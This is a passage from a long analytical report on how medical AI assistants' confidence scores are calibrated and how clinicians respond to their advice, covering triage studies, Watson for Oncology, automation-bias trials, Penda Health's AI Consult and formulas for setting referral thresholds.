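The researchers' own method, MedConf, checks whether there is enough information for the diagnosis. It searches medical sources for the 15 most relevant passages on the suspected disease and uses them to list the expected symptoms. The model then marks each symptom as supported by what the patient said, contradicted by it, or missing. For example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. MedConf gives this diagnosis a confidence of 30 out of 100 because the symptoms that best indicate appendicitis are still missing.

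On the invented patients, MedConf raised Llama-3.1's discrimination by 0.129 over the average of the 27 existing methods. That average includes some very weak methods, so the gain over the best existing method must be smaller. MedConf still suits medicine well, because a low score comes with a list of missing facts that a doctor can ask about.

### When better calibration helps

The simplest way to correct a model's confidence is to rescale its probabilities. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two open models on exam questions and found both strongly overconfident. Softening all of a model's probabilities by the same rule, using a single fitted number, removed most of the calibration error. But letting the models skip low-confidence questions helped substantially only for the more accurate model. The Arabic and English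 questions came from different exams, so the results can't show whether the language itself affects confidence.

The study also used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers large enough that it should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The sets met this guarantee in every setting, but they were informative only when the model was accurate. A set containing nearly every option almost certainly includes the right one but is of little use to a doctor.

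Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, shows that a better calibration score doesn't always lead to better decisions. Jev doesn't generate text but assigns a probability to each possible answer the user supplies. Its developers trained these probabilities to match how often such answers are right. On MetaMedQA, Jev's calibration error was 6.3 points, compared with 14.6 for GPT-6 Sol, and its discrimination was slightly better. Yet when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho accepted only roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, about 94% were right for both models. GPT-6 Sol answered more questions correctly overall, which made up for its worse calibration and discrimination.

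On the DiagnosisArena cases, Jev was right only 59.8% of the time, and its discrimination fell to 0.65. It gave a sixth of its answers at least 90% confidence, and about one in four of those was still wrong. GPT-6 Sol gave that much confidence in 71.1% of the cases and was right in 91.1% of those. The researchers ran each model only once and asked GPT-6 Sol to state its probabilities in text, so the comparison reflects the two products as used, not the best that either could do.

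Some evidence also suggests that training can make abstention useful. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models to state their confidence more accurately when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. When the models declined to answer below a set confidence, the trained version made fewer wrong recommendations per 100 patients than the others, which kept making recommendations even on difficult sets.

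### Harmful and missing advice

Unlike an exam answer, which is right or wrong, advice about a patient can be partly right and still dangerous. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 patients' questions to Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model.

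*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of harm. Its test has 100 cases in ten specialties, based on real requests for advice that general doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. It also has 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. For each case, three doctors rated every plausible action on a nine-point scale, from clearly harmful to clearly necessary. Software then checked which actions each assistant had recommended.

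Twenty language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources, most of them tested in May and June 2026, gave advice that could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four search-based tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have been less safe than using even the worst assistant, since it risked severe harm in 37% of cases. All the models did somewhat worse on variants of the cases, although the correct advice was the same.

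More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. Confidence scores are poorly suited to catching omissions because each score applies to something the assistant has written. If an assistant recommends four suitable actions with 95% confidence in each but leaves out an urgent scan, all four scores could be perfectly calibrated and the patient would still be in danger. The assistant would need a separate score for the likelihood that the whole plan is complete. Wu and colleagues graded the advice itself, so we can't tell from their harm rates whether the worst plans came with lower confidence.

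Some of the omissions are less alarming than they sound. Many concerned counselling or follow-up, and the grading software often counted an action as missing if the assistant had only implied it. A doctor using the advice as a second opinion would probably have filled in some of these gaps. On the other hand, the researchers called an error severe only if all three raters did, so they may have undercounted severe errors.

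Which assistant leaves things out also depends on the kind of case. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several time-critical scenarios, but 4 in one about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour safer), where no other model scored above 2. An average across all scenarios would have hidden this weakness.

### Deciding how urgently a patient needs care

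Patients also use assistants with no doctor checking the advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, is therefore one of the most important things to test.

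*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health assistant in January, days after its launch. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and reassurance from friends, which gave 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to patients who could have stayed at home.

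The 52% comes from only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the assistant made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% is therefore not an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, but it does show that the assistant could repeatedly miss the same dangerous case. In one asthma response, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, and then explained this away.

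The prompt asked for a confidence rating with every response, but the article does not report how those ratings related to the errors. The researchers describe poor "calibration at clinical extremes", meaning that the advice was too mild for emergencies and too urgent for minor complaints. This differs from calibrated confidence, because an assistant could usually give advice of the right urgency and still attach equally high confidence ratings to its right and wrong answers.

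*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) challenges the method of Ramaswamy and colleagues, who made the assistant choose one of four triage levels. A patient would normally ask a question in their own words and could get advice such as "go to hospital if this gets worse". The paper compares the two formats on 17 scenarios. The objection is reasonable, but a hospital that wants an assistant to sort patients automatically would need it to choose a level.

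*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each triage decision. Of the 1,665 ratings available, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots had judged less urgent. A clinic that sent every answer without a high rating to a clinician would have reviewed about 73 answers and caught none of the missed emergencies. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) also examines calibration in triage, but its public test sets include only 62 cases from CARE-Bench, too few to measure calibration precisely.

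Recent models do better in some areas of triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three assistants on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the high-risk scenarios, where such errors matter most, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, based on 50 responses per assistant.

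### Who decided what was correct

Nearly all these studies took their correct answers from experts. Examiners wrote the answer keys, three doctors set the triage levels from published guidelines, and panels rated the actions in NOHARM. The published cases in DiagnosisArena come with a final diagnosis, which is a firmer standard than a preference about treatment. None of these labels shows whether patients who followed an assistant's advice lived longer or had fewer complications.

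As with Watson, confidence that is well calibrated against such labels predicts what the experts would say. But the labels in NOHARM are considerably better than Watson's, which came from one or two doctors per cancer. At least two of the three raters for each case were specialists, the raters worked independently, and the researchers published how often they agreed. For actions that were clearly suitable or unsuitable, the three ratings fell within three adjacent points on the scale 95.5% of the time.

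There is less evidence from real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies of triage tools and found that between 2% and 17.2% of assessments recommended too little urgency. No study reported a serious injury attributed to the tool. This is somewhat reassuring, but studies can only report injuries they look for, and not all of the tools reviewed were chatbots.

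The choice of specialties also limits how useful these results are to a cancer hospital. Neither Omar and colleagues' five specialties nor NOHARM's ten included oncology, although NOHARM's included blood diseases. In Boie and colleagues' exam questions, calibration error differed more than threefold between specialties, so an average over general medicine is a weak guide to calibration in oncology. Oncology also has many of the features that made confidence unreliable in these tests, including incomplete histories, rare diseases and plans in which one missing step can matter more than several correct ones.

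## Testing what clinicians do with the advice

A confidence score can protect a patient only if it changes what a clinician does. A specialist who already knows the right treatment gains little from good advice and can reject bad advice, while a less experienced doctor may accept both. Watson for Oncology had both kinds of users. More recent trials have measured how doctors respond when an assistant is wrong.

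### Watson's users

Scientific American reports that oncologists at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida asked Watson for advice on a 73-year-old with lung cancer and got a chemotherapy regimen they had already chosen. "It's fine," said Sujal Shah, one of the oncologists. He said later that the journal articles that came with the advice had made him more confident in the plan, but that Watson had not helped him decide or given him any new information.

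At UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's advice nearly 100% of the time. That figure came from Nan Chen, whose company owned most of the hospital, so he had a reason to present it favourably. Chen said that patients of doctors with little or no cancer training were now getting top-level expertise. Watson may well have been better than the alternative there. But a hospital that follows nearly all of a system's advice also accepts nearly all of its mistakes, and the blinded panel in Bangkok rejected 24% of Watson's green options. Nobody on the staff at UB Songdo had the training to check the advice that way.

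Some users also misunderstood whose advice they were getting. K. Adam Lee, a medical director at Jupiter, said the hospital told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation", although doctors at one New York hospital had trained it. A doctor who believes that specialists everywhere agree on a treatment has more reason to drop an objection to it.

At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat in a room with five doctors while a large screen showed Watson's recommendations. Uhn Lee, who ran the programme, said this helped junior doctors challenge their seniors, because it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to keep arguing against the evidence on the screen. This is useful when the senior doctor is wrong, but the same embarrassment could stop a senior doctor from objecting when Watson is wrong, even though the senior doctor is the person most likely to notice the mistake.

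### Novices and experts at Hackensack

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* compared how much Watson influenced specialists and non-specialists at a cancer centre in Hackensack, New Jersey. The researchers picked 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer at random from the centre's records and wrote a description of each. Three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose treatments for some or all of these cases. Each doctor then saw Watson's options for 25 to 50 of those cases, along with data from the company Cota on how similar patients had been treated and how long they had survived, and chose again.

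| Doctors | Choices made twice | Green before | Green after | Red before | Red after | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 78 | 80.8% | 80.8% | 10.3% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Specialists in other solid tumours | 105 | 66.7% | 86.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% | 39.0% |
| Blood cancer specialists | 234 | 60.7% | 88.5% | 24.4% | 3.0% | 39.3% |

If green and orange both count as acceptable, the ten participants the paper calls "novices" improved from 75.5% to 95.3%, while the breast cancer specialists went from 89.7% to 88.5%. The researchers concluded that Watson could improve novices' treatment decisions.

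The study clearly shows that Watson changed the novices' minds, but it is weaker evidence that their decisions improved. The researchers graded every choice by Watson's own colours, so a doctor who always copied the green option would have scored 100% even if the advice was bad. The colours have some independent support, because the unaided specialists chose a green or orange option in 87.9% of their 223 answers. So most of the novices' changes were probably towards options a specialist would have accepted.

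But after seeing Watson's advice, the novices agreed with it more than the specialists did. They chose a red option 4.7% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the specialists. The two groups did not answer exactly the same mix of cases, so this comparison is rough, but it is consistent with novices following Watson even where specialists thought it was wrong.

In seven cases, at least two of the three specialists disagreed with Watson. One patient was an 85-year-old whose cancer had spread to five lymph nodes. Watson favoured hormone treatment, but all three specialists chose chemotherapy. The specialists did not change their choices in any of the seven cases after seeing Watson's options. The paper doesn't separately report the novices' choices in these cases, which would have been the best evidence on over-reliance.

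The study also had no group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without Watson, so some of the change could have come from a second look. The doctors did not have their usual time to research a treatment, which probably made Watson look more useful. Because Watson's options and Cota's data appeared together, we can't tell which of them changed the doctors' answers. IBM and Cota supported the work, according to Healio's *Cognitive computing platform may help oncologists deliver subspecialist-level care* (2018), and employees of both were among the authors.

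### Changed decisions at Manipal

In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues tested whether Watson could change the decisions of a full tumour board. Between 2016 and 2018, the board at Manipal in India chose treatments for 1,000 patients with breast, lung or bowel cancer. It then looked at Watson's recommendations and supporting evidence, and changed its decision in 136 cases (13.6%). The board attributed 55% of the changes to recent evidence for a newer treatment, 30% to a more personalised alternative, and 15% to new insights from patient data and clinical experience.

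IBM presented this as better decision-making. Spike (2019), in *As IBM Moves Forward, Study Finds Promise in Watson Health Decision-Making*, quotes Mehool Patel of Watson Health saying that "about 14% is a large number of patients". That is a lot for an experienced board, but a changed decision is an improvement only if the new treatment was better than the old one. The published figure would be 13.6% whether 100 of the changes helped and 36 did harm, which would make Watson valuable, or the reverse, which would make it dangerous.

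The abstract reports no patient outcomes and no independent rating of the changed decisions. The study was "blinded" only in that the board made its first decision before seeing Watson's. The doctors who changed their minds gave the reasons themselves, and a doctor who had simply deferred to Watson would be unlikely to say so.

In the blinded comparison in Bangkok, the panel rejected exactly one treatment in 66 pairs, and 47 of those 66 rejected treatments were Watson's. Doctors who had switched to Watson's option in all 66 cases would have made 47 decisions worse and 19 better. The board at Manipal could choose which advice to accept, so it presumably did better than that. An outside panel could have determined whether the board's changes were improvements by rating the old and new treatments for the 136 patients without knowing which was which.

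### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. A doctor who follows the advice isn't necessarily showing this bias, since the advice is often right.

Suppose an adviser is right for 90 patients out of 100. Without help, a specialist would also be right for 90, and a generalist for 60. The specialist notices eight of the adviser's ten mistakes, and the generalist notices one. If both accept all the good advice and correct every mistake they notice, the specialist ends up right for 98 patients and the generalist for 91. The generalist gains more from the advice (31 patients, compared with eight), but nine of the adviser's mistakes reach the generalist's patients, while two reach the specialist's.

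Suppose the adviser is poorly suited to the local patients and is right for only 50 of them. If the doctors still notice the same share of its mistakes, the specialist catches 40 and is right for 90, no worse than without help. The generalist catches five and is right for 55, which is worse than having no adviser, and is unlikely to notice the problem. So bad advice does the most harm in the hospitals that good advice would help most, and those hospitals are also the least able to test it themselves.

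A reliable confidence score would help generalists most, because it could partly make up for their inability to spot mistakes. That inability also means an overconfident score would do the most damage when generalists use it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by controlling whether the advice is right. In a well-known early experiment, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with AI recommendations, some of which were systematically biased. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and a visual explanation of the AI's prediction did not remove the effect.

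Other experiments found that explanations made little difference. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients each. An AI suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. Whether the explanations influenced the doctors was unrelated to how useful the doctors rated them. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The further gain was not statistically significant.

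*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary references. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

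Doctors given the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For naming the correct top diagnosis, the rates were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

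These averages include the three cases with good advice. If the doctors given flawed advice did as well on those cases as the other group, they would have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5), nearly 30 points below the other group's average.

The trial is good evidence that a short course doesn't make doctors immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether they would have done better without an assistant, because every doctor had access to one. Half the cases in the flawed group contained a planted error, far more than a hospital would tolerate. With errors in 5% of cases, a loss of 30 points on each would lower average accuracy by only 1.5 points, and good advice on the other cases could easily make up for that. But doctors may check less carefully when errors are rare.

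### Citations and false reassurance

Doctors may also judge advice by the evidence displayed beside it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave their own final answer.

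The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to a disagreement depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA.

| Disagreement | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Doctor switched in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) | Doctor switched in 17 of 50 cases (34.0%) |
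| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Doctor held firm in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) | Doctor held firm in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) |

The citations worked much like a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. It was therefore sensible to trust supported answers more, but that trust also made doctors more likely to accept the supported answers that were wrong. A confidence score that is usually right could well have the same effect.

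The bottom row contains only 48 cases, so its percentages are imprecise. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. A doctor already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, in which case the answer changed the doctor's mind, not the citation.

In this study, doctors lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. They failed to switch in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors who used it. If the doctors had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it, they would have been right 94% of the time.

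CORA's answers were worth considering even when no citation seemed to support them. In those cases, when only one side was right, it was CORA 50 times and the doctor 25 times. A low confidence score is a reason to doubt the advice, but it doesn't mean the doctor's own answer is better. To decide between them, the doctor would need to know how reliable each is on that kind of question.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

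Several trials have found that a doctor with an assistant does no better than the assistant alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 doctors, some of whom had access to GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which the AI did help doctors. In one, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing patients but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Doctors with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

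The same pattern appears in a crossover trial of lung pathology, in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI assistance. Pathologists confirmed a correct diagnosis in 4,327 of them and corrected a wrong one in 477. The other 460 probably all ended in a wrong diagnosis. If so, the model was right in at least 340 of those, because its displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings.

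Test cases make an assistant look better than it would on a ward, because somebody has already selected the relevant facts and written them down. A doctor with a real patient may have a good reason to reject advice that seems right from the written facts. Still, warning doctors to be sceptical could do harm if it makes them reject good and bad advice alike.

### A safety net in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an assistant called AI Consult that comments on clinicians' decisions. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The clinician types the patient's history, the diagnosis and the prescription as usual. Whenever the clinician moves out of one of these fields, GPT-4o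 reviews the entries so far, using instructions that include Kenyan guidelines.

If the assistant finds no problem, it shows a green tick. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. Doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits, sampled from nearly 40,000, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped analyse it.

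The researchers also compared the tool's final colour with the raters' judgements.

| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours helped in judging the clinician's diagnosis and treatment but were useless for judging whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. Even when the tick was green, the raters found a treatment error in a third of visits.

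*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel judged the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often with the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days (for example, the patient returned with the same symptoms) in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

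The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Over-reliance does not seem to have been the main problem at Penda. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

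Several design features probably limited over-reliance. Clinicians had to record their own view before the tool commented on it, so they had no ready-made diagnosis to accept. The tool interrupted them only about serious concerns, and they could overrule it. But neither study compared this design with one that gave the AI's answer first, so we can't be sure that these features reduced over-reliance. Low engagement could also explain why clinicians followed so little of the advice.

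Efforts to get clinicians to act on warnings could eventually lead them to follow wrong ones. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool at first left red warnings unresolved almost as often as clinicians without it would have. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff, and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% of visits, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. A lower rate is good when the warnings are right, but a clinician who correctly ignores a wrong warning also gets a worse score. Penda could avoid this by not counting warnings that a reviewer agrees were wrong.

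### A percentage, a hedge or nothing

None of these trials randomly assigned clinicians to see a percentage, a verbal hedge such as "probably", or no indication of confidence, so we can't tell from them which display leads to the best decisions. But their results suggest limits on what any display could achieve.

A display can't help if the score hardly varies. Changing the word "high" to a percentage would not have helped anyone find the mistakes of the chatbots that gave that rating to nearly all their psychiatric triage decisions. Hospitals should also be wary of choosing a display based on doctors' preferences, because the intensive care doctors' opinions of the explanations were unrelated to how much the explanations influenced them.

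A well-calibrated confidence score can improve a doctor's decisions on doubtful cases and worsen them on the others. Suppose an assistant makes 100 recommendations, 80 with 95% confidence and 20 with 50%. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, four of the confident recommendations and ten of the doubtful ones are wrong. Without seeing the scores, a doctor catches half the mistakes in each group, which leaves 93 correct decisions. With the scores, the doctor studies the doubtful cases and catches seven of the ten mistakes, but accepts the confident recommendations without checking them. The total is still 93, but all four confident mistakes now reach patients instead of two.

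Showing clinicians an AI's reasoning may help them reject its advice when the reasoning is visibly bad. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected an AI's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts. In 49 of those cases, they did not rank its final output first. But the physicians also trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones. Visible reasoning offers less protection when a wrong argument is plausible.

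Hiding all low-confidence advice could be a mistake too. In the lung pathology trial, AI assistance improved accuracy at every level of the model's confidence, so even the less certain predictions seem to have been useful. The trial did not test whether pathologists should see the confidence figure.

A hospital could compare the displays by randomly assigning clinicians to four groups. Three would receive the same advice, shown with a percentage, with a hedge or with neither, and the fourth would work without the assistant. The advice should include some errors given with high confidence and some with low confidence. The hospital should report separately how often clinicians adopted good advice and how often they resisted bad advice, because an average can hide a change in either.

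Such a trial needs many wrong recommendations. If doctors resist 65% of them with one display and 50% with another, reliably detecting the difference would take about 170 cases per group in which the doctor starts out right and the assistant is wrong, or more if each doctor contributed several. CORA produced only 48 such cases in 736 answers, so the researchers would have to plant errors in test cases instead of waiting for them to occur.

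## Setting a confidence threshold and checking it in use

A hospital that relies on a confidence score must set the score above which a clinician can act on the advice without referring the case to a specialist. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong action would do compared with the burden of a referral. The hospital also needs enough cases of its own to show that advice above the threshold is as reliable as its scores indicate.

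### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the advice is right, H the harm if a clinician acts on wrong advice, and R the cost of referring the case, including the specialist's time and any harm from the delay. Acting on the advice costs (1 − p) × H on average, while referring the case costs R. Acting is therefore better only if

(1 − p) × H < R, which means p > 1 − R ÷ H

If a wrong action is 100 times as bad as a referral, p has to be above 0.99; if it is ten times as bad, p has to be above 0.90. In *Jeopardy!*, a threshold of about 50% was enough because a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained.

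The formula assumes the specialist is always right. If the specialist is wrong in a share e of these cases, the expected harm of a referral is R + e × H, and the threshold falls to 1 − R ÷ H − e. With H at 100 times R, a specialist who is wrong 5% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.94. If the only alternative is a generalist who is wrong 40% of the time, it drops to 0.59. The lower threshold is a fair argument for using imperfect advice in places like the Mongolian hospital that had no cancer specialists, provided somebody has measured p there.

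Nobody can measure H and R exactly, and comparing a patient's injury with a specialist's time is partly a moral judgement, but a rough ratio is enough to choose between 0.90 and 0.99. The ratio also differs between decisions, so a hospital needs a higher threshold for starting chemotherapy than for choosing a skin cream. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* proposes deferring to a clinician whenever the entropy of a model's prediction exceeds a limit. That limit also has to vary with the stakes, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. A prediction split 95% to 5% has the same entropy whether the less likely outcome is a rash or a fatal bleed.

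In the formula, p is the share of answers that prove right, which may differ from the confidence the assistant displays. On the MetaMedQA exam, about 14% of the answers that GPT-6 Sol rated at least 90% confident were wrong. A hospital that accepted all of those answers would have had a p of about 0.86, which is too low if it needed p to be above 0.90.

### How many local cases are enough

As the earlier calculation showed, finding no errors in 300 patients is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n cases without an error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below

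3 ÷ n

It therefore takes about 300 cases without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A perfect result on 106 cases, the number used to train Watson for ovarian cancer, would have supported only a claim that the error rate was below 2.8%.

All 300 must be cases in which the advice passed the threshold. If only 40% of answers pass, the hospital must check about 750 patients to collect them. One mistake raises the requirement to about 470 accepted cases, and two raise it to about 630. If the hospital moves the threshold just above a mistake to exclude it, it has fitted the threshold to those patients and needs 300 new accepted cases to test it.

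Reviewers also miss mistakes. If they recognise only half, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the hospital needs about 600 cases in which reviewers find no mistakes.

### The errors that referral leaves behind

A hypothetical assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The hospital refers the 200 least confident answers to specialists, who find and correct 60 errors. The other 800 answers contain 40 errors, so their error rate is 5%, compared with 10% for the original 1,000. The specialists also review 140 answers that were already right.

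Whether this is a good policy depends on H and R. The table assumes that specialists correct every error they see.

| Policy | Errors left | Total cost if H = 10R | Total cost if H = 100R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 100 | 1,000R | 10,000R |
| Refer the 200 least confident | 40 | 600R | 4,200R |
| Refer everybody | 0 | 1,000R | 1,000R |

If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a referral, referring the 200 is the best of the three policies. If it is 100 times as bad, the hospital should refer everybody, so the assistant saves the specialists no work. The break-even point is H = 20R, because referring the other 800 answers prevents 40 errors, which is 20 referrals for each error prevented.

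The assistant was confident in the 40 wrong answers that remain. A higher threshold would catch some of them, but perhaps not all. Suppose that 15 of them have the highest score the assistant gives, and that 485 right answers have the same score. With any threshold, the hospital must either refer all 500 or accept all 500, and 3% of those are wrong. It can't reach a 1% error rate with this score unless it refers every case. To find the 15 errors, it needs information other than the score.

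*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* cites a real example, a study of antibiotic resistance by Papangelou and colleagues in which the method marked 12.5% of cases as uncertain and detected half of the model's errors. That is somewhat more efficient than the invented example, which referred 20% of cases to catch 60% of errors, but the method still missed half of the errors. The test may also have been small, since its reported coverage of 93.75% is exactly 15 in 16.

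The same review describes what should happen to uncertain cases. The laboratory can test the bacteria directly, or an infectious disease specialist can assess the patient. If waiting would raise the risk of death, doctors continue with a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which works against many kinds of bacteria. A hospital that sets an assistant to abstain needs a similar plan for each kind of decision, including for nights when no specialist is on duty.

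### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers instead of one, lets a hospital choose the error rate first and then work out the threshold from its own cases. *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, a study of coronary artery disease, sets out the usual procedure. The hospital collects calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the model. For each one it calculates

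s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct answer)

A high s means that the model gave the correct answer a low probability. The hospital sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, q, where α is the error rate it will tolerate. For a new patient, the set includes every option for which 1 − probability is at most q.

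With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every treatment to which the model gives at least 30%. If the model gives drug A 55%, drug B 35% and drug C 10% for one patient, the set contains A and B. If it gives drug A 92% for another patient, the set contains only A.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This holds because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 patients, so the new score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be good or well calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

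A hospital could let clinicians act on sets with one option and refer the other cases. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* sensibly interprets a set with both possible outcomes in lung cancer as a sign that the measurements so far can't settle whether the treatment will work, not as a prediction that it will fail. The patient then needs closer monitoring or more tests. Larger sets can be less helpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with labels that several experts had given the same images, and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often added unlikely ones.

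### Why the guarantee can fail

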